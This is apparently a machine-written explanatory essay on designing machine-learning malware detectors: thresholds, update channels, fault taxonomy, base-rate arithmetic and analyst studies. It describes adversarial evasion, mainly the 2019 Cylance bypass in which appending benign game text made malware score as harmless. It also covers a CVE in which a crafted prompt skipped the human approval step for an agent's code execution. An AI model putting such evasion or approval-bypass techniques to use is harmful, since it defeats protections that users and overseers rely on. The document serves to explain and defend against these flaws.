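# Safety by design for machine-learning components in security products

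## Learned components in security products and how they are built and updated

Safety by design means reducing a product's risk through choices made during development, rather than relying on repairs after release. In security software, it matters most for learned components, the parts whose behaviour comes from training data rather than hand-written rules. Antivirus programs, mail filters and network intrusion detectors all contain them. Most learned components are detectors, which classify files, messages or events as malicious or benign. Detectors make mistakes, as all statistical models do, but attackers profit from these mistakes. Detectors can also often stop programs and remove files on the machines they protect.

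Security products still rely heavily on handwritten rules such as signatures. A signature describes a known piece of malicious software (malware) closely enough for a program to recognise it. The antivirus vendor Trend Micro, for example, pairs a scan engine with a file of patterns characteristic of known viruses. Signatures are so specific that they seldom flag harmless input, but for the same reason they can miss a slightly altered attack. Stack Overflow's *When the sensor starts thinking* (2026) describes this limit for network signatures. Vendors add learned components to catch more of what signatures miss, since a model trained on millions of examples may recognise malware that nobody has yet described.

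### One file, from arrival to action

Suppose an employee downloads a program to a Windows laptop that runs an endpoint product (security software for individual computers and servers). A driver in the operating system notifies the product of the new file. The product must then turn the file into something a model can process, a step called feature extraction.

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides data on 3.2 million files and code that turns each file into a list of 2,568 numbers. These include the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, matches for 76 strings and string patterns, and details of the digital signature. Another 88 numbers record errors and warnings from parsing the file, which are useful because malware that its makers have compressed or modified often fails to parse properly.

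The model maps the list to a score between 0 and 1. Joyce and colleagues used gradient-boosted decision trees, a common choice for this task. Each tree is a short chain of comparisons on single features and ends in a small positive or negative number. The model adds the numbers from all its trees and converts the sum into the score.

The product raises an alert or acts when the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold flags fewer harmless files but lets more malware through. Customers often have some control over this tradeoff. For example, Microsoft lets administrators of its Defender antivirus pick a blocking level, and warns that higher levels are more likely to block legitimate files. The strictest level blocks every unknown program.

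The comparison produces a verdict, which leads to an action. An alert only informs a person. A block stops the file from running, quarantine moves it to an isolated store from which an administrator can restore it, and deletion removes it. Microsoft lets customers set a separate action for threats rated low, moderate, high and severe, so the same mistaken verdict can take a minute of an analyst's time at one company and disable a working program at another.

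Commercial products chain several models. Microsoft described how its antivirus handled one file in February 2018, when a new campaign of Emotet, a banking trojan, reached a computer in North Carolina. A model of 20 decision trees on the computer rated the file as probably malicious, based on the sequence of processor instructions the antivirus observed while emulating the program. The computer then sent a description of the file to Microsoft's servers, where about 30 larger models ran in parallel. At least nine of them classified it as malware. A further layer combined the models' outputs with reputation data and lists of allowed files, and the servers sent back an instruction to block the file. Such a reply takes a fraction of a second. Within a minute the computer had also uploaded the file itself, and slower neural networks identified the malware family. Microsoft chose this case to advertise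 a success, so it does not show how often the process fails.

The current product still divides the work between the device and the cloud. According to Microsoft, small models on the device return a verdict within milliseconds, and the device refers unknown threats to the cloud. It blocks some suspicious files from running until the cloud models return a result, which takes seconds.

### Mail, networks and assistants

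Mail filters handle far more files than they can examine closely. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gmail therefore starts with a fast signature check. If the check finds nothing, a file router determines the attachment's type and passes it to a scanner that specialises in that type, such as PDF documents or Windows programs.

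Gmail routes files to scanners partly with a learned component, Google's open-source Magika, which identifies file types. Magika does not classify files as malicious or safe, but a wrong answer can send malware to a scanner unsuited to it. Google's *Magika* page says it processes hundreds of billions of files a week across Gmail, Drive and Safe Browsing. Each file type has its own confidence threshold, below which Magika returns a generic label such as "Unknown binary data" instead of a guess.

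Network intrusion detectors process traffic in the same way. Snort, an open-source detector that Cisco maintains, added a learned component called SnortML in 2024. In the published design (Snort, 2024), a model takes the parameters of a web request and outputs the probability that they contain an exploit, meaning input crafted to abuse a software flaw. Whether SnortML raises an alert depends on that probability, and an administrator can configure the alert to block the traffic as well.

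Assistants built on language models are the newest case and fit the path least well. ESET, an antivirus vendor, sells one that analyses incidents and advises security analysts, and markets it to companies with limited IT staff. Elastic's assistant troubleshoots the security product itself. *Elastic Defend now covers 800+ vulnerable drivers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the assistant returns a root cause, commands to run and data to collect. These assistants produce advice, with no single score to compare with a threshold, and the harm from an error depends on what the analyst does with the advice.

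### The production line

Vendors repeat the process of building a detector for as long as they sell the product. They start by collecting samples. According to Joyce and colleagues, large vendors gather files from customers' machines and exchange them under sharing agreements. Some also run decoy systems to attract attacks. Cisco reports that its research group, Talos, analyses 2,000 new samples a minute, or nearly three million a day.

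The samples must next be labelled, and they arrive too fast for staff to do this by hand. At ESET, automated algorithms pre-process incoming samples, and engineers and analysts then decide which are malicious. Joyce and colleagues instead based their labels on the verdicts of about 70 antivirus products, obtained through the scanning service VirusTotal. They labelled a file malicious if at least five products without known business ties detected it, and harmless if no product detected it in a scan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. They discarded files that met neither condition.

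Joyce and colleagues found 6,315 files that no product detected at first but that later met the standard for malware. A model trained on labels finalized on the first day would have learned to treat these files as harmless.

The vendor then trains the model on the labelled files and evaluates it on files that were not used in training. Joyce and colleagues trained on 52 weeks of files and evaluated on the following 12 weeks, which imitates how a product must judge files newer than its training data. After evaluation, the vendor releases the model. Customers' machines send back new samples, customers report mistakes, and the vendor uses both to build the next version.

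### Counting the errors

An evaluation measures two kinds of error. False positives are harmless items that the detector classifies as malicious, and false negatives are malicious items that it classifies as harmless. The test set of Joyce and colleagues contains 303,000 harmless files and 303,000 malicious ones. With its threshold set to misclassify 1% of the harmless files, their detector caught 94.48% of the malicious ones. That is about 3,030 false positives and 16,700 false negatives.

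| | Judged malicious | Judged harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 286,274 true positives | 16,726 false negatives | 303,000 |
| Harmless files | 3,030 false positives | 299,970 true negatives | 303,000 |

The detector catches 286,274 of 303,000 malicious files, a true-positive rate of 94.48%. It wrongly flags 3,030 of 303,000 harmless files as malicious, a false-positive rate of 1%. Of its 289,304 "malicious" verdicts, 286,274 are right, a precision of about 99%.

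The first two rates each come from a single row of the table, but precision combines the rows, so it depends on how common malware is in the data. Precision is 99% here only because half of this test set is malicious. On an ordinary office computer, where nearly every file is harmless, precision at the same threshold would be far lower. Joyce and colleagues note that many malware detection tasks need a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

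### Four things that change at different speeds

People speak of "updating the antivirus" as though it were one operation. An endpoint product has at least four parts that a vendor can replace separately:

- The program code is the application itself, including any drivers.
- The detection engine is the machinery that opens files, emulates them and applies the rules.
- Detection content is the data that the engine reads, such as signatures, rules and settings.
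- The model is the set of numbers that training produced.

Microsoft's antivirus illustrates the first three. The release that Microsoft listed on September 4, 2026 had separate version numbers for the platform (the program code), the engine, and "security intelligence", Microsoft's name for detection content. Microsoft updates the platform and engine monthly, while security intelligence can change several times a day.

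Vendors differ most in how they update the model. CrowdStrike updates the models on customers' machines only with new versions of its sensor, the program installed on each machine (*Remediation and Guidance Hub*, 2024). Customers may stay one or two sensor versions behind. Cisco delivers SnortML's models in the same packages as its other detection updates, separately from software releases. Microsoft said in its account of the Emotet case that it retrained most of its cloud models daily. Models on a vendor's servers can change without the customer installing anything. A customer who holds back new program versions may therefore still receive new models.

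Vendors test the less frequently updated parts of a security product for longer, which is reasonable only if the frequently updated parts can do less damage. The standard counterexample is the CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024. The company released a content update that contained only configuration data, not code. The update supplied 21 input fields where the sensor expected 20, which caused the sensor to read memory out of bounds and crash Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. No learned component caused the failure, but models reach customers through similar channels.

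### Why the updates are frequent and the privileges high

Days or weeks can pass between when a new exploit appears and when a tested rule against it reaches customers, according to Stack Overflow, and customers are exposed in the meantime. Help Net Security gives the example of vulnerable drivers, which are legitimate, signed system software with a flaw that attackers use to disable security products. Attackers learn of such a driver the day it becomes public, but a vendor's protection may have to wait for the next product release. Elastic therefore separated its rules for vulnerable drivers from its release cycle. Its system monitors three public sources, generates rules automatically and deploys them at once. It began with 65 rules in 2023 and now covers more than 800 drivers.

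Many endpoint products have high privileges because they run partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a program can observe and control nearly everything on the machine. *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (Microsoft, 2024) lists the reasons for running there. A kernel driver can see the whole system, start before most malware does, and process heavy network traffic quickly. It is also hard to switch off, even for an intruder with administrator rights. The drawback is that a failure in the kernel can bring down the whole machine, whereas an ordinary application that fails can restart.

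That trade-off is shifting. In *What's next*, Microsoft announced on November 17, 2026 that a new Windows 11 platform was generally available. The platform lets security products monitor files and processes, and block activity, from user mode, the less privileged level where ordinary applications run. Bitdefender and Sophos planned their first products on it for the end of 2026, and most other vendors planned theirs for 2027. CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu described the platform as a way to augment kernel-level protection, so kernel drivers will probably remain common for some time.

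### What design adds to testing

Testing a finished product works best when someone can state the correct output. *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) contrasts a function that computes tax deductions, which developers can check against the tax code, with a model that transcribes speech. Nobody can write down the correct output for every recording, and developers use machine learning because they cannot specify the function. Detectors lack such a specification too. An evaluation estimates how often a detector errs on a sample of files, but the average can hide poor performance on some groups of files. For example, the models of Joyce and colleagues performed poorly on the 6,315 files that antivirus products had initially missed.

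Kästner concludes that the rest of the system must tolerate some wrong answers. He points out that software engineers have long built safe systems from unreliable components, but still debate whether machine learning requires new methods or only stricter use of existing ones.

In safety by design, developers therefore also decide what happens when the detector is wrong. They decide which actions it may take without a person, whether someone can undo them, and how much of the machine a faulty update can affect. Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment* explains that the company confines its daily detection updates to user mode because they come too often for the slow release process that its drivers go through. Microsoft still tests each update, but if a faulty one gets through, this restriction makes a system crash less likely and lets the device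 recover automatically.

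## Errors, unintended behaviour and exploitable flaws: how they differ

The amount of protection a product needs against its detector's failures depends on their cause. A detector may miss a malicious file because no model is perfect, because training produced a rule its designers didn't want, or because an attacker built the file to evade it. Each miss counts as one false negative in an evaluation, but the risks and repairs differ.

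### Faults, errors and failures

The usual vocabulary comes from research on dependable computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant until an input activates it, and many errors never lead to a failure.

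Suppose a model has been trained to give too much weight to one string of text as a sign that a file is harmless. This fault stays dormant until the model scans a malicious file containing the string. The model then computes too low a score, which is the error, and the detector passes the file, which is the failure. The endpoint product that contains the detector may still work, because a component's failure is only a fault in the larger system. If another part of the product stops the malicious program when it starts encrypting documents, the product has not failed.

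Statisticians use "error" more loosely, for any wrong answer, as in "error rate". In the stricter vocabulary, a wrong verdict is a failure of the detector. Every detector fails in this sense, but Avižienis and colleagues speak of a dependability failure only when a system's failures are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable, so someone has to decide what is acceptable.

They also measure failure against what the system is for, which may differ from its written specification. A system can meet its specification and still fail its users, in which case the fault lies in the specification. They concede that such failures can be "subjective and disputable". Such disputes are likely with detectors, which have no complete specification.

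### Safety, security, hazards and vulnerabilities

In the same vocabulary, safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Security combines confidentiality, integrity and availability, and amounts to the absence of unauthorised access to the system's state or handling of it. A detector threatens safety if it quarantines a hospital's medication software, even when no attacker is involved, and threatens security if it fails to flag a password stealer. The same weakness can threaten both, since an attacker who knows how to provoke false positives can make the product disable the hospital's software.

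A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions, such as medication software being quarantined when nurses need it. Avižienis and colleagues define a vulnerability as an internal fault that lets an external fault harm the system, and an attack as an external fault with malicious intent. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities, uses the term more broadly. According to *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021), CERT/CC counts any conditions or behaviour that let someone break a security policy, even if the policy is unwritten or the code has no fault.

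*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines both terms as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and adds only that safety engineers commonly use one and security professionals the other. This usage reflects a difference in method. A safety engineer can often estimate how frequently the dangerous conditions will arise, while a security engineer has to assume that somebody will create them on purpose.

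### Three ways to miss a file

The simplest case is a statistical error on ordinary input. For example, a model may classify a malicious file as harmless because it resembles harmless files in every feature the model uses, even though nobody arranged the resemblance. More data or better features may lower the rate of such errors, but some will remain.

A shortcut is a rule that satisfies the training objective without satisfying the designer's intent. Suppose nearly all the harmless files in a training set have valid digital signatures and few of the malicious ones do. A model that relies mainly on the signature will match most labels, which is all the training objective rewards. But it will also flag a small developer's unsigned tool and pass malware signed with a stolen certificate. If the training objective is the model's specification, a shortcut is a specification fault, because the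 model can meet the specification without doing what the designer intended.

An attacker can trigger an exploitable flaw at will. Many shortcuts are exploitable, but only if the attacker can easily reproduce the feature without breaking the malware. A model that classifies files as safe because they are already present on a million computers is using a kind of shortcut, but new malware can hardly build up that history quickly. An exploitable flaw may also be unrelated to training, such as an ordinary programming mistake in the code that opens files.

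### Two detectors with the same score

Two hypothetical detectors each miss 1 in 1,000 malicious files. The erratic detector's misses follow no pattern that anyone can find. The predictable detector misses every file that contains a certain block of text, which happens to appear in 1 in 1,000 malicious files, and no others. On a test set with 303,000 malicious files, the number Joyce and colleagues used, each detector would miss about 303.

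If attackers learn of the block and copy it into a share *c* of all malicious files, the predictable detector's miss rate becomes *c* + (1 − *c*)/1,000, while the erratic detector's rate does not change.

| Share of malicious files with the copied text | Missed by the erratic detector | Missed by the predictable detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 303 | 303 |
| 5% | 303 | about 15,400 |
| 50% | 303 | about 151,700 |
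| All | 303 | 303,000 |

The test measured how often each detector failed on files that attackers had already written. That rate reasonably predicts how often the erratic detector will fail on next month's files, but not how often the predictable one will, because the predictable detector's rate reflects only how many attackers had used the block of text so far, and attackers control that number.

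An attacker gets a program past the predictable detector at the first attempt, and can do the same with the next program. Against the erratic detector, the attacker must keep altering the program and retrying. If each altered version has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of *n* versions succeeds is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10% for 100 versions and 50% for 693. An attacker who automates the work and owns a copy of the product can try 693 versions, so random misses don't guarantee safety. The successful version will also pass on every computer that runs the same model until the vendor reacts, though finding it doesn't help the attacker with the next program.

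Avižienis and colleagues call a fault solid if someone can reproduce its activation and elusive if nobody can do so systematically. The predictable detector has a solid fault. They also warn that faults with a common cause tend to produce similar errors, which may make several components fail together. A second detector that relies on the same block of text would therefore add little protection.

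An evaluator could tell the two detectors apart by checking whether each one's 303 misses have something in common. This works only if some malware in the test set contains the block. If none does, the predictable detector gets a perfect score and looks better than the erratic one.

### The Cylance case

In 2019, something close to the perfect-score variant happened to CylancePROTECT, an endpoint product from BlackBerry's subsidiary Cylance that relied on machine learning more than most competitors. Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, chose it to test what they called "pure AI" protection. In a project that took about a week, they found that its model was strongly biased in favour of a popular video game, and that adding text from the game to a malicious file made the file look harmless. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI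 antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, this worked on all of the ten most common malware samples of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384.

The product scored files from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most harmless). SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution* reports that the score for one version of Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool, rose from −852 to +999. The article traces the bias to Cylance's developers, who had put some of the game's program files on a list of trusted software, perhaps to stop false positives. That fix may have created false negatives.

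In dependability terms, the fault was the excessive weight given to the game's text. It lay dormant because malware writers had no reason to include that text, so an evaluation on malware in circulation would probably not have revealed it. Adding the text activated the fault, the score of +999 was the error, and the verdict of "harmless" was the failure.

BlackBerry (2019) replied on July 21, three days after Skylight published. It denied that the bypass was universal and described it as a way around one anti-malware component "in certain circumstances". Skylight meant that the same text worked on nearly any malicious file that reached the detector, while BlackBerry was referring to the whole product, which also had controls on memory and scripts. The detector clearly failed, but the number of misclassified files does not show whether those other controls would have stopped the malware once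 it ran.

For the repair, BlackBerry's engineers added checks to the parser, the code that extracts features from a file, to detect manipulated features. They also changed the model to detect when a few features outweighed the rest, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

CERT/CC's vulnerability note *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (August 1, 2019) gives a success rate of about 85% for the reported method and 50% in Cylance's internal testing. CERT/CC considered the attacker's effort low at either rate. It expected the patch to stop the specific text that Skylight had used and to make similar bypasses harder to find, but thought that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It inferred this from neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and acknowledged that it knew of no public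 evidence on whether the structure of program files makes tampering harder.

BlackBerry then commissioned a test from SE Labs, an independent testing company. SE Labs altered common malware with Skylight's techniques and some others, and BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that the updated product caught every variation. BlackBerry's announcement does not give the number of files tested. The result is reasonable evidence that the reported flaw was gone, but weaker evidence against CERT/CC's concern about manipulations nobody had yet tried.

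### Is a learned weakness a vulnerability?

Ashkenazy, one of the researchers who found the Cylance flaw, told SearchSecurity that they "did not consider this to be a software vulnerability" and called it a passive bypass. But BlackBerry, the vendor, called it a vulnerability in its statement, as did CERT/CC.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the most detailed case against applying the word "vulnerability" to models. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list that gives each known vulnerability an identifier so that vendors and customers can be sure they mean the same one. A CVE entry must describe a weakness in a product that violates confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA argues that a model fooled by a crafted input is still applying its parameters as trained. It compares the model to a database that correctly answers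 a malicious query, where the fault lies with the application that let the query through. It also argues that, since all models are open to such attacks, an entry for one of them would give its users nothing to act on. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model deliberately poisoned to plant a backdoor, because the altered model is a specific object that people can track and replace.

The opposing view is based on outcomes. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) summarise it in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* by saying that a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability, whether it exploits a database or a language model. CERT/CC's definition leads to the same conclusion, since a customer who buys an antivirus program has at least an implicit policy that known malware should not run. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper,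 adds the practical argument that too many organisations that adopt machine learning are unaware of its weaknesses, and that established vulnerability management routines would make them pay attention.

NVIDIA's database comparison is weak for detectors, because a detector's purpose is to judge hostile files, while nobody expects a database to judge the motives of the person querying it. To decide whether a model deserves a CVE entry, NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model failed its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough that an identifier would help users fix it. Cylance arguably meets both criteria. The product passed malware it was meant to stop, the weakness came from one vendor's treatment of one game, and customers could check whether they had the version from July 21 or later.

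The argument is much stronger against a general weakness. Attackers can force misclassifications in neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard training method. In March 2020 CERT/CC published a note that treats this as a vulnerability in the algorithm itself. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution, recommended measures that make attacks harder, and notified no vendors because the note concerned no particular product. Such a warning is useful to designers but gives administrators no patch to install.

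It seems best to call a learned weakness a vulnerability when an attacker can trigger it reliably in an identifiable product and the vendor can change that product. The CVE entry would name the product and its versions. NVIDIA might accept this much, since it wants CVE entries to be assigned to applications. General susceptibility to evasion is better described as a weakness of the technology, and an isolated statistical error is neither a vulnerability nor a weakness of the technology.

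### How the databases treat such cases

The CVE programme has found the boundary hard to draw. In January 2025, its AI working group told the CVE Board, which oversees the programme, that answers to a survey on when to assign identifiers were "surprisingly mixed" (CVE Board, 2025). The group was still clarifying basic terms such as model, system and parameters. By October, the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products with AI (CVE Board, 2025). It emphasised that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's position.

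CVE-2026-78379, an August 2026 entry in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, fits that approach. It concerns Strands Agents Tools, Amazon's set of tools for AI agents, in which a crafted prompt could bypass the step where a person approves code before it runs. The entry lists the affected versions and gives the fix as an upgrade to version 0.8.5 or later, without calling for any change to the language model that processes the prompt.

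CERT/CC's note on Cylance lists no CVE identifier, but the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2023) records the case as AVID-2023-V004 and classifies it as an adversarial example. A security team that follows only the CVE list could therefore overlook a documented weakness in a product it uses.

Vendors' own policies are no more uniform. Piao and colleagues examined 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Where policies took a position on particular weaknesses, 80% accepted reports of adversarial examples, the category that includes the Cylance bypass; 71% accepted prompt injection; and only 27% accepted jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its restrictions. The sample covers AI companies in general, so antivirus vendors, who are used to hearing from hostile researchers, may do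 better.

### Disclosure and repair

In 2019, Ashkenazy and Zini published their finding without warning Cylance because they did not regard it as a vulnerability. They withheld the game's name, and afterwards gave Cylance the technical details it needed for a fix. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, still called the disclosure "completely irresponsible". Loeb had a point, since customers faced the same danger whatever the finding was called. Advance notice is sensible when publication would help attackers before the vendor can respond, as it would have here.

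Reporting a machine-learning flaw to only one vendor may not be enough. CERT/CC expected that Skylight's method of finding manipulable features would work on other products that use machine learning. In conventional disclosure, a coordinator can alert every vendor that ships the same faulty code, but two detectors can share a weakness without sharing any code. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argue in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) that machine learning needs a specialised disclosure process for reasons like this.

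Longpre and colleagues tried to connect the existing reporting channels. They surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that some took only vulnerabilities and others only incidents, and that the forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. Recipients do not share reports with other affected companies by default. The system Longpre and colleagues built accepts flaws of every kind, including hazards that have not yet harmed anyone, so reporters do not have to settle which term applies before they report a problem. It can also send one report to several developers and databases. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes it as the first formal pathway for such reports.

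Repairs are harder to verify in machine-learning components than in ordinary software, where an engineer who fixes a missing length check can often show that the faulty line can no longer cause the problem. Cylance could have blocked the game's text within hours, but Ashkenazy expected attackers to defeat such a fix easily. He thought a real repair meant choosing different features, relying less on text, retraining the model and validating it thoroughly, which is far more work than sending out a new virus signature. A vendor should therefore retest with new files and new added content as well as the reported samples. Some detectors prevent this kind of bypass by design, because adding content can never make a file look more harmless to them.

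Both CERT/CC and the Skylight researchers recommended keeping older methods such as signatures alongside the model. Ashkenazy and Zini acknowledged that the vendor then has to maintain several detection systems and loses the low resource use and infrequent updates expected from pure machine learning.

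## How many errors a detector may make: base rates, costs and requirements

Error rates that are acceptable in one product can make a detector useless in another, depending on how rare malware is where the detector runs and on what the product does after a "malicious" verdict.

### Why most alarms can be false

The base rate is the share of all inputs that are malicious. Judging a test by its error rates while ignoring the base rate is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains it with a medical example. A test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, the test flags 99 of the 100 who are sick and 9,999 of the 999,900 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being ill.

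For a detector, the corresponding figure is precision, the share of alerts that are right. Bayes' rule gives it as the probability that an input is malicious (M) once the detector has raised an alert (A):

P(M | A) = P(A | M) × P(M) / P(A)

Alerts come from malicious and harmless inputs alike, so P(A) is the sum of the two contributions. With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of malicious inputs that the detector catches and *f* for the false-positive rate, the rule becomes:

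precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Axelsson applied this to an imaginary network with a few dozen users. Its computers write 1,000,000 log records a day, and two intrusions leave traces in ten records each, so *b* is 0.00002. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be right. The detection rate matters much less. If it fell from 100% to 70% while the false-positive rate stayed at 1 in 100,000, precision would drop only from 66% to 58%.

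Axelsson chose these inputs as reasonable guesses, because real intrusion figures were hard to get. He also expected a security officer to start ignoring a system whose alarms were mostly false. Nobody had tested this in intrusion detection, so he relied on research into operators of power stations, mills and ships.

### A thousand office computers

Antivirus programs face the same problem. Saxe and Berlin (2015), in *Deep Neural Network Based Malware Detection Using Two Dimensional Binary Program Features*, described an early neural-network detector from the security company Invincea. It caught 95% of malicious programs at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and each customer machine ran about five previously unseen programs a day. Suppose a company has 1,000 such machines, and that 1 new program in 10,000 is malicious. (The last figure is an assumption for illustration.)

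The machines then run 5,000 new programs a day, of which 0.5 on average are malicious. The detector catches 0.475 of these and wrongly flags about 5 harmless programs, so its precision is 0.475 / 5.475, or about 9%. Over 20 working days, the company's analysts see about 100 false alarms and nine or ten correct ones.

The next table shows the precision of a detector that catches 95% of malware, for other base rates and false-positive rates.

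| Malicious share of new programs | False-positive rate 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 49% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 9% | 49% |

About half the alerts are right when the false-positive rate equals the base rate. A developer who wants better precision should therefore usually reduce false positives first. In the example, catching every malicious program would leave precision at 9%, while a tenfold cut in false positives would raise it to 49%.

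### From a score to a probability

Precision is an average over all alerts, but a product has to decide about one file at a time. A score of 0.9 usually doesn't mean a 90% probability that a file on a customer's network is malicious, because malware is far more common in training data than on customers' machines. In Saxe and Berlin's data, 81% of the files were malicious.

They corrected for this by measuring how often each score occurs among malicious files and among harmless ones, and then applying Bayes' rule with the customer's own base rate. The calculation is simplest in odds:

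odds of malice = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (frequency of the score among malicious files / its frequency among harmless files)

If a file's score is 100 times as common among malicious files as among benign ones, the chance that the file is malware still depends on the base rate. That chance is about 50% if 1 file in 100 is malicious, and about 1% if 1 in 10,000 is. Saxe and Berlin had no measured base rate for each customer and used a rough belief about how risky the network was, so the accuracy of their probabilities depends on that guess.

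### The threshold that costs least

Let *p* be the probability that a file is malicious, C_FP the cost of acting on a harmless file, and C_FN the cost of leaving a malicious one alone. Assume that correct verdicts cost nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × C_FP is less than *p* × C_FN, which rearranges to:

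*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a missed malicious program costs $10,000 on average and a false alert costs $10, or about ten minutes of an analyst's time. The product should then raise an alert whenever *p*, the probability that a program is malicious, exceeds 10 / 10,010, or about 0.1%. Ten minutes is realistic, because *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports median times of 8 to 21 minutes per ticket, including interruptions, for three analysts who had an AI assistant.

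If wrongly deleting a working program costs $2,500, the threshold for deletion rises to 2,500 / 12,500, or 20%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a score must be at least 10 times as common among malicious files as among harmless ones to justify an alert, and at least 2,500 times as common to justify deletion. Quarantine falls in between because it can be reversed.

These thresholds compare each action with doing nothing. A product that can either alert or delete must also compare the two actions. The assumption that correct verdicts cost nothing does not hold in this comparison, because malware keeps running until someone responds to the alert. If that delay costs $1,000 on average, deletion beats an alert only when *p* exceeds 2,490 / 3,490, or 71%. If the malware does all its damage before anyone can respond, as fast ransomware might, the delay costs the full $10,000 and the threshold returns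 to 20%.

The formula has a weakness when the threshold is low. A threshold of 0.1% accepts alerts that have 999 chances in 1,000 of being false, which makes sense only if the analyst reads the thousandth alert as carefully as the first. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is expensive when intruders are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. In practice, a team also needs a daily limit on alerts and a threshold high enough to stay within it.

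*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports that the retailer Target suffered from both problems in 2013. Target's new malware detector raised an alarm about the program that attackers were using to steal customers' card data. A team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The detector could have deleted the program automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. This setting is common, according to the paper, because security teams fear disrupting the business. The choice proved expensive for Target, though nobody knows how many working programs the detector would otherwise have deleted.

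### What analysts report

The dollar figures above are invented, and real ones have to come from the people who handle the alerts. Most of these people work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems for attacks.

For "99% False Positives", Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and 2 disagreed. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate, and the paper attributes most of the false positives to "benign triggers", where a rule correctly matches behaviour that has a legitimate reason. For example, one intrusion detector kept correctly reporting outdated versions of Java, which were common at many companies. Only two survey participants used tools based on machine learning, so the study is weak evidence about learned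 components.

The study also contradicts *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019), which found that practitioners did not consider false positives a major problem. The earlier study also found that managers and analysts disagreed with each other, so the answer may depend partly on whom researchers ask. Neither sample was large, and Alahmadi and colleagues recruited theirs through senior contacts. Bridges, Iannacone and colleagues (2018) interviewed 13 people for *How do information security workers use host data?* and found that hardly anyone would talk to them unless someone at the institution already trusted the research team.

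Logs can supply counts that interviews can't. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million alerts from one SOC between 2018 and 2022. Yang's slides on the study (2024) also list 227 reports of real attacks, but these go back to 2002, so dividing 227 by 115 million would not give the precision of the alerts.

Language models have changed what practitioners worry about. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, all of whom had used such models. Most valued the models for writing reports and summarising threat news, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection. They mainly feared that an analyst would trust a model that had dismissed a real attack, so a majority wanted the models to err towards false positives.

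The arithmetic makes this shift understandable. Suppose an assistant reviews the roughly 109 monthly alerts from the thousand office computers and misjudges 5% of the false ones and 5% of the real ones. That leaves about 5 false alarms a month instead of 100. But about once every two months, the assistant also dismisses a real attack that the detector had already caught.

The practitioners disagreed about automatic action, and their reasons imply different estimates of C_FP. One analyst thought that wrongly locking an account did little harm, since an administrator could unlock it the next day, and that acting late was the greater risk. Another considered automated actions too dangerous. A manager pointed out that isolating a critical server or blocking a partner's domain disrupts business. All three can be right because they had different actions in mind.

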